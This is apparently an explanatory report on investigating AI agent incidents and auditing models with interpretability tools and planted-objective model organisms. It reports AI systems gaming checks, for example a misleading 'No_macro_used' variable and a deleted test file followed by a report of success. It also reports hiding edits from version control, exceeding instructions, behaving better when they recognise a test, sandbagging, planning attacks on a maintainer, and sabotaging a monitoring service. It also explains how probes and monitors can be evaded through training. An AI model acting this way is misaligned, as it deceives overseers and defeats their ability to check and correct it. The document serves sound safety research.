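An edited transcript may contain contradictions that a real one would not. AISI's summaries still described a plan to attack the maintainer, alongside evidence that the plan was wrong and, in one version, an order not to carry it out. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this contradiction. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a real instruction about scope would more often come from the system prompt or the user, and the model might have given it more weight there.

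Earlier misbehaviour in the context can also encourage more of it. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of the new scenarios, but it frequently attacked when the researchers resumed it from the incident summary, even in versions where it said that an attack would harm real people. Some of the difference may come from the scenarios, but the resumed runs also began with a victim already chosen and the code already prepared. AISI deliberately uses the same set-up in another test, where a model inherits a history of sabotage and can either continue it or report it. AISI cautions that models may never encounter such contexts in reality. Tests like this measure how often a model fails to correct a bad course of action, rather than how often it starts one.

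Simulated tool results introduce another difference, and capable models look for signs of it. In one run, Opus 5 considered whether a website's security certificate would pass a real cryptographic check or whether the result was made up. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left Astra out of the incident replays.

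Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, spoken or not, that it is probably being tested. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely because nobody would get hurt, so the test would overstate the danger. If it suspects a test of its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of its answers. Searching the chain of thought for evaluation awareness can therefore miss suspicions that a direct question brings out, though the question may also give the model the idea.

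Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in the new scenarios, but they also recognised the alignment test far more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 said that a real maintainer was simulated.

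All of these experiments depended on Mythos 5 still being available. OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack before outside investigators could rerun it. A successor is a poor substitute. In the 100 scenarios, the rate for Mythos 5 was about 200 times the rate for Mythos 5.1.

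## Reading the model's internal activity

Reruns show which edits change an agent's behaviour, but not what the model computes between reading the text and acting on it. An investigator can recompute the storage agent's activations for Friday evening, but these are unlabelled numbers, and most of the work is finding out what they represent.

Finding information in a model's activations is much easier than showing that the model used it. A model that has just read a file about backups will represent backups somewhere in its activations, whether it goes on to delete them, protect them or do something unrelated. To attribute the delete command to that representation, an investigator needs evidence that the model would have written something else without it.

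### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests for one concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects passages where the concept is present and passages where it is absent, and records the activation vector h that the model computes for each one at a certain layer. A fitting procedure then finds a vector of weights w and a constant b, so that the score

w·h + b

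is above zero when the concept is present and below zero when it is absent. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. If h is (2, −1, 3), w is (0.5, 1, 0.4) and b is −0.6, the score is 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, and the probe reports the concept. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the calculation is still cheap enough to run on every token.

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of passages, which may not be the intended concept. If most of a researcher's examples of unauthorised deletion involve an annoyed user, the probe may detect annoyance instead. Testing the probe on passages from a different source exposes some of these mistakes. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal activity.

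With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher doesn't have to choose a concept first. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The autoencoder rewrites the whole vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number, zero or above, that gives the strength of that direction at this token. In the standard version, training minimises

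‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets a price on activity. The price pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few directions remain to interpret. Researchers call these directions features, and they name each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly.

A feature's label can be wrong. A feature labelled "concealment" because it is active in spy novels might also be active in a manual on hiding spreadsheet columns. The dictionary of features may also lack the concept an investigator needs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such gaps as unpredictable. If no feature for disobeying an administrator is active, the model may not have represented disobedience, or the dictionary may have no feature for it.

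### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the output. Attribution graphs address this by tracing a chain of features from the prompt to one chosen output token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers build a replacement model, in which interpretable features (30 million of them for Haiku) stand in for the neurons. For a given prompt, the direct contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

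contribution = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of the source and w_(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them. The researchers discard the small contributions, group similar features by hand, and draw what remains as a diagram.

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so a memorised shortcut operates alongside the two-step reasoning.

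The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features inside Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". These results show that Haiku used its representation of Texas, which a probe for Texas could not have shown.

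Some tests of this type are weaker than they look, because the way the researchers apply a change guarantees that certain intermediate features will respond as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Haiku answers the sum 36 + 59 correctly, and the graph contains two routes to the answer that run in parallel.

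One route estimates the size of the result. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and this activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

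The researchers identified these features by recording their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a grid of those sums, a feature for results near 92 appears as a diagonal band, while the lookup feature for 6 and 9 appears as points spaced ten apart.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. Its reply described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph shows no sign of this method. The researchers also traced the answer within this longer conversation and found the same features involved as before.

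The model's account is partly right, since Haiku does rely on a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but it never carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding emerged because it produced correct predictions. The model need not have been lying. Similarly, if the storage agent gave a sensible account of how it chose the files, it could be repeating how a careful administrator would have chosen them.

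The lookup feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year is the volume number plus the year before the journal's founding (36 + 1959 = 1995), so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers swapped the lookup feature for one that handles 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the model had used the feature there too.

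### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another experiment, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate this cosine directly. In one version it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

In a second version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. The true cosine is about 0.755, if the angle is in radians. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by.

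Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning ended at the new one. When they instead gave Haiku a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, it did compute the root and kept to the right answer whatever the user suggested.

Hint experiments had already shown that models follow hints without mentioning them. The graph helps explain how the hint produced a particular false step. But the researchers chose an artificial problem and had a good idea of what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model used the hint at all. The method doesn't trace the causes of the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens each position draws on.

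That gap would matter in the case of the deleted backups. A graph might show that a sentence in the maintenance notes contributed to the delete command, but not why the model treated that sentence as an instruction. The developer would need to know why to fix the problem.

### Descriptions in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser V reads a vector and writes a description. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average of

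‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so V learns to write descriptions from which R can recover as much as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip. For their NLAs it was 60–80%.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary passages. They found little evidence of a hidden code in the descriptions, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

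NLA descriptions can suggest a cause that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, a mistake the developer could fix.

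In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph gave further evidence of the early calculation. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive. The transcript alone would have shown only that the agent misreported a tool result.

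An NLA's typical error is to invent details. The description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true than isolated ones. Someone with the transcript can check claims about the text, but not claims about what the model was considering. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

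NLAs are also slow. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a million-token transcript would mean generating 500 million tokens. The researchers consider describing more than about ten thousand tokens impractical. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have had to pick a few passages from each transcript to describe.

### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model runs and measures the effect on its behaviour. To build a steering vector v for a concept, researchers commonly average the activations on prompts where the concept is present, and subtract the average on matched prompts where it is absent. They then replace h with

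h + αv

at one or more layers. A positive α strengthens the representation, and a negative α weakens it. If weakening it changes the behaviour, the representation probably helped to cause that behaviour.

Another way to make the vector is with an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user message asking for an odd one. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the NLA's description of one token in the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two rebuilt vectors as v. Adding v at that single token made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The model had therefore used its representation of the reward when it chose a number. However, small changes to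 the prompt altered the behaviour, and the behaviour apparently does not replicate on Anthropic's public service.

The main risk with steering is that it pushes the model into a state it would never reach by itself. A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so researchers need random vectors for comparison. A vector can also represent more than the concept it is named after. If the prompts for "being tested" also sound more formal than their matched controls, subtracting the vector will also make the model's writing less formal. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may have had a second copy of the information elsewhere.

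### Evaluation awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic used steering to investigate whether an early version of Claude Mythos Preview behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. It reported the results in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The researchers built three vectors, for being tested, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when observed. They built random control vectors from sentence pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They weakened each representation with a strength of 0.1, which was about the most they could use before the output became strange. A strength of 1.0 equals the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer.

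Weakening the three representations made misbehaviour moderately more common, and the model wrote less often that it might be in a test. Its help with harmful requests increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the representations weakened by steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore probably depended on recognising that it was being tested. It is hard to say how much, because the vectors may also have weakened the model's caution more generally. Prompts about being monitored probably have a lot in common with prompts about acting carefully.

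Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for the same awareness in Opus 4.6. They used it to describe the model's internal activity at 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was in a test. The flagged share fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to sound more realistic.

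Nobody can observe the model's actual belief, so the researchers check whether these readings move in the expected direction, and they don't treat the percentages as probabilities. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the NLA readings showed less awareness than the model had openly written down, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often didn't include the relevant passage.

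### Signs of concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic also reports two training episodes in which Mythos Preview's activations suggested reasoning that its text did not contain. In one, the model used macros despite instructions prohibiting them, and put an unused variable called No_macro_used, set to True, at the top of its script. For those tokens, the verbaliser produced descriptions of the variable as a trick to mislead automated checks.

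In the other episode, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. When its fix broke another test, the model deleted that test's file, writing that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never mentioned grading in its text, but descriptions of its internal activity did at about 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to include one.

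Anthropic states that it did not test whether this hidden reasoning about graders affected what the model did. The system prompt for the second task mentioned rewards, so some representation of grading is unsurprising. Researchers could test for an effect by removing that sentence from the prompt and rerunning the episode, or by weakening the representation through steering. The readings show that information about grading was present when the model deleted the file, but without such a test they do not establish that it caused the deletion.

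Outside commentaries describe further cases. Huang reports that an early version of the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the version-control software to keep the edits out of the history. Such cases made up less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the related reasoning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also mentions these features, and notes that the model once shut down more jobs than it had been told to.

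In the file-editing case, the behaviour already looks like concealment, so the features add only a little evidence. They suggest that the history wasn't lost by accident, because the model was representing concealment at the time. But the same features might also be active when a model reads about someone else's cover-up or writes a warning against one. Comparing their activity in this case with their activity in harmless transcripts about hidden edits would show how strong this evidence is.

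### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study with a faster way to turn activations into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ affects the model's final vectors, at that token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 passages to get one matrix per layer, J_ℓ. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

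lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h) )

W_U is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token, norm is a standard rescaling, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in its output, across many contexts.

In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. While the model is still processing that sentence, the list includes "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose is changed to 1,000 mg, a standard amount, the list includes "safe". In another example, the lens shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection.

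The second example is relevant to whether Copilot had recognised the planted instructions, which EchoLeak left open. If the storage agent's maintenance notes had contained a planted sentence, and words such as "injection" had ranked highly as the agent read them, the company would have some evidence that the agent had recognised it. Training the agent to spot such sentences would then be the wrong fix.

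The study also shows that a representation can be present without controlling the output. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then started its answer with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. The model still argued for that option in 88% of cases, and it never switched to the one it preferred.

Researchers also removed representations to test their causal role. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the representations of those words could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. According to Anthropic's summary, when researchers stopped Claude from using this whole set of representations, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. The lens therefore cannot read a good deal of the model's processing, which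 might include a simple trained habit of deleting large files.

The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also produces so many words that some will look suspicious by chance. Reading the top ten words at 40 layers for each token of a 1,000-token response gives 400,000 words. An investigator should decide which words would count as evidence before looking, and check how often they appear in ordinary runs.

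The study compares these representations to the "global workspace", a neuroscientific theory of how the brain makes some information available for reasoning and speech. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and report that the study changed before publication partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. It concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, but an investigator can use the lens without settling this.

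### Simple probes against large dictionaries

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes that could use only a few autoencoder features, most clearly on kinds of prompts missing from the training examples. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

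For an investigator who already knows what to look for, this is a good reason to use a simple probe. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but argue that finding the right one is often harder. Nobody would have built a probe for rough addition near 92 before seeing the graph. But a dictionary can suggest only the concepts it contains, and Anthropic's dictionary for Mythos Preview had no feature for grader awareness. NLAs have no fixed dictionary, but their descriptions include invented details. In the CHIVE experiments, tools that describe activations also rarely connected a cause with its effect on behaviour.

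### False alarms on rare events

A company could run these tools on all of its agents' transcripts to look for misconduct. *Section 4b*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes how Anthropic did this during training. An automated system sampled transcripts, flagged those in which a chosen feature reached the 99th percentile of activity, grouped them, and filtered them for concerning behaviour. If Anthropic computed the percentile from those same transcripts, each feature would flag about one transcript in a hundred regardless of content, so the filtering matters a great deal.

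How far to trust an alarm depends on how common the misconduct is. Let π be the share of transcripts with real misconduct, t the share of these that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent transcripts that it flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

πt / ( πt + (1 − π)f )

Suppose a company has a million transcripts, one in 10,000 contains a deliberate cover-up, and the detector catches 90% of the cover-ups. Suppose also that its false-alarm rate, f, is 4%, the share of Anthropic's internal coding transcripts that the NLA check flagged for evaluation awareness. The detector then catches 90 of the 100 cover-ups and raises 39,996 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 445 is real.

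A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 false alarms, and 8% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the company would need to test the detector on roughly 33,000 innocent transcripts without a false alarm. Anthropic's figure of 4% comes from two flagged transcripts out of 50, and is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

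The 4% also depends on how many tokens the check samples. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, a check that sampled 50 descriptions per transcript would flag nearly 5% of innocent transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Requiring the same claim at several tokens would reduce the false alarms but would also miss brief signs of misconduct.

The calculation is very different after a known incident. If investigators of the missing backups initially thought there was a 20% chance that the agent had knowingly defied its instructions, an alarm from the same detector would raise it to 85%. But they would need to use the false-alarm rate for similar transcripts, in which an agent deletes important files by mistake. If the detector flagged 30% of those, perhaps because any large deletion activates the relevant features, the alarm would raise the chance to only 43%.

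### Missing pieces and spoiled signals

Failing to find a problem inside a model is only weak evidence that the model has none. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. If a method would reveal a hidden objective in a quarter of the cases where one exists, a clean result would lower an initial suspicion of 10% only to 7.7%. The researchers say that a failure to find problems would justify only a very modest change of mind about whether a model is dangerous.

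Training can also make these signals less reliable, much as penalising a written plan to cheat can teach a model not to write it down. If a developer penalises a high probe score, training can lower w·h + b by changing the activations only along the direction w. A vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,095 other independent directions, and the same information could move into those while the behaviour stays the same. A newly fitted probe might find the information again, but the old probe's low scores would be misleading. Developers create a milder form of this pressure whenever they use internal readings to decide which training tasks to repair and then keep the changes after which the readings no longer indicate a problem.

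Gurnee and colleagues showed that training can change J-lens readings without using the lens. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through 10,000 tasks with a question, such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it only on its answers. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the lens during uninterrupted runs, and the model behaved better in those runs. When the researchers removed the new representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

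In that experiment, the reassuring words reflected a real change in behaviour, but the researchers knew this only because they removed the representations and measured the effect. Other training might produce the same words without the better behaviour. A developer could guard against this by using some detection tools only for audits, never for training decisions. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer, because almost all the findings on leading models described here come from Anthropic's own researchers, working on weights that nobody else can inspect.

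## Testing the tools on models with planted objectives

People who investigate a real incident can't check their conclusion against a known answer. If the storage company's investigators conclude that the agent had learned a shortcut, nobody can tell them whether they overlooked a hidden objective, so a method that is often wrong may look as good as one that rarely is. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to have a flaw they chose, then testing whether an investigator can find it. They call the trained model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study. If the investigators don't know what the flaw is, the experiment is called an auditing game.

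### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train a language model on far more answers than people could rate. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit these mistakes to score higher, even when this makes its answers worse for the user.

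One way to plant such an objective is to train the model on invented documents about it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adopts this technique from the 2025 game and gives an example of the background story the documents share. In this invented story, Oxford researchers examine over 500 reward models from 20 companies and find that they favour certain behaviours users don't like. Follow-up studies confirm this, and one also finds that reward models give very low scores to any answer that mentions reward-model errors, and higher scores to a plausible excuse. A model trained on many such documents learns what the supposed biases are and that admitting to them scores badly. Marks and colleagues also trained their model directly to conceal its objective under questioning.

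According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four human teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams did so by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active. The game also introduced a technique that needs no access to activations. The investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when it speaks as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

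Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Repeating the game would narrow that range, but people who have played it know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes replacing the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. In one example, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by testing the model's answers.

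The agent solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. If ten runs each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). Combining runs therefore seems to lose some correct answers, unless the runs tend to fail together. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so the results may overstate its ability.

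Interpretability and searching the training data were both key to the agent's successes. The search probably helped so much because of how the researchers planted the objective. If the training data includes documents that describe a flaw, a search can find something close to a written answer. The storage agent's training data probably has no document describing a tendency to delete backups. A search might still find practice tasks that rewarded deletion, much as Anthropic found the faulty translations behind Opus 4.6's answers in Russian.

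Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model, so outside researchers can try their own methods on it.

### How much access an auditor needs

Outside auditors can rarely search a company's training data or read its model's activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data, code and the results of internal tests.

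A main argument against relying on black-box access is that a model has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter and will miss failures with unusual triggers. Auditors also can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

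White-box access could in principle provide evidence that a model lacks a particular failure. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's activations, the model would have nothing to base the adjustment on. This would be much stronger evidence than a set of answers that show no adjustment, though in practice a classifier can also fail because the auditor chose the wrong kind of classifier.

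Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, a 2025 study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. This result supports Casper and colleagues' argument.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for an informative audit because it is easy to repeat, works whatever is inside the system, and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a model that can recognise a test, like the one Santos-Grueiro trained to comply whenever a prompt signalled evaluation. The two papers are still compatible, since an auditor can need black-box testing even if it is not enough on its own.

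Access can also differ by type. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues had excellent outside-the-box access but did not have even black-box access to the main model.

Companies worry that auditors with more access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their methods through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.

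### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to compare auditing tools. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. One version of PRISM-4 subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

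The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained another set on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, again in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained models to imitate answers with the confession edited out. In KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), they used those answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

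The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and the researchers gave it one other tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any of the ten was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

Three of the tools change how the agent samples text from the model. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual markers of a conversation. User sampling has the model write the user's message. Prefilling starts the model's answer with words the agent chooses. In the stronger version of each tool, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent receives all the results. The agent could also use summaries from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool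 in which an auditor model plays out invented scenarios with the model under test and a judge model scores the transcripts.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
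| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but they require more control than an ordinary chat window provides, so their success is weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues than it looks. An auditor with only a chat window would be in the position of the agent that scored 35.5%. The best tool, text completion with a helper model, may also have worked partly by leaking training data, because a model trained on documents about its own flaw may continue a piece of raw text with similar material. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups of models trained on documents, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations.

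The training method affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned to imitate non-confessing answers, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the latter group, which was the hardest, nine of the 12 additional tools lowered the success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

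Tools that read or changed activations helped most on the easiest group, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered average success by three to four percentage points.

### Why a useful tool may not help the agent

Before the full experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool alone by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

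Agents often failed to use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When an agent had prefilling, it often forced the model to start with words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model fixed much of this by generating the varied prompts itself.

Noisy tools also distracted agents from better methods. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agents then investigated the false confessions. If an investigator steered the storage agent towards honesty and it confessed, that confession might also be false.

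Even good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The same tool helped much more with a model biased against AI regulation. On the version from the easiest group, the agent identified the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government.

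These gaps are partly due to the small model running the investigation, and a more capable agent might close some of them. A more serious limitation is that every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent was instructed to find one. The experiment therefore measures how often an auditor misses a flaw, but not how often it reports a flaw in a harmless model. An investigator with ten guesses would also have to find out which was right.

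### Telling saboteurs from harmless models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, and used two versions without such training as controls. One saboteur, asked to repair a monitoring service that kept crashing, emptied the lists of warning signs it looked for and reported that the service was fixed. The researchers ran Petri on all five models with about 700 starting instructions, which produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher who had done Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

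He got all five right, which random guessing would do one time in 32. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company. He was less sure about the harmless models, giving each of them a chance below 50%.

The automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two correctly, but those transcripts had little effect on averages taken over thousands of others, many of which contained minor misbehaviour. The human auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that Petri's judge had rated as bizarre rather than harmful.

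The saboteur models had not been trained to conceal their goal, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that sabotaged the company this openly. They leave subtler sabotage, and models that recognise the audit, to future work.

### What the auditor is told

An automated auditor's findings also depend on the material it receives. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had two auditor models use Petri to test two target models for three behaviours in coding tasks. They ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target, behaviour and supplied material. A panel of judge models scored each audit from 1 to 10.

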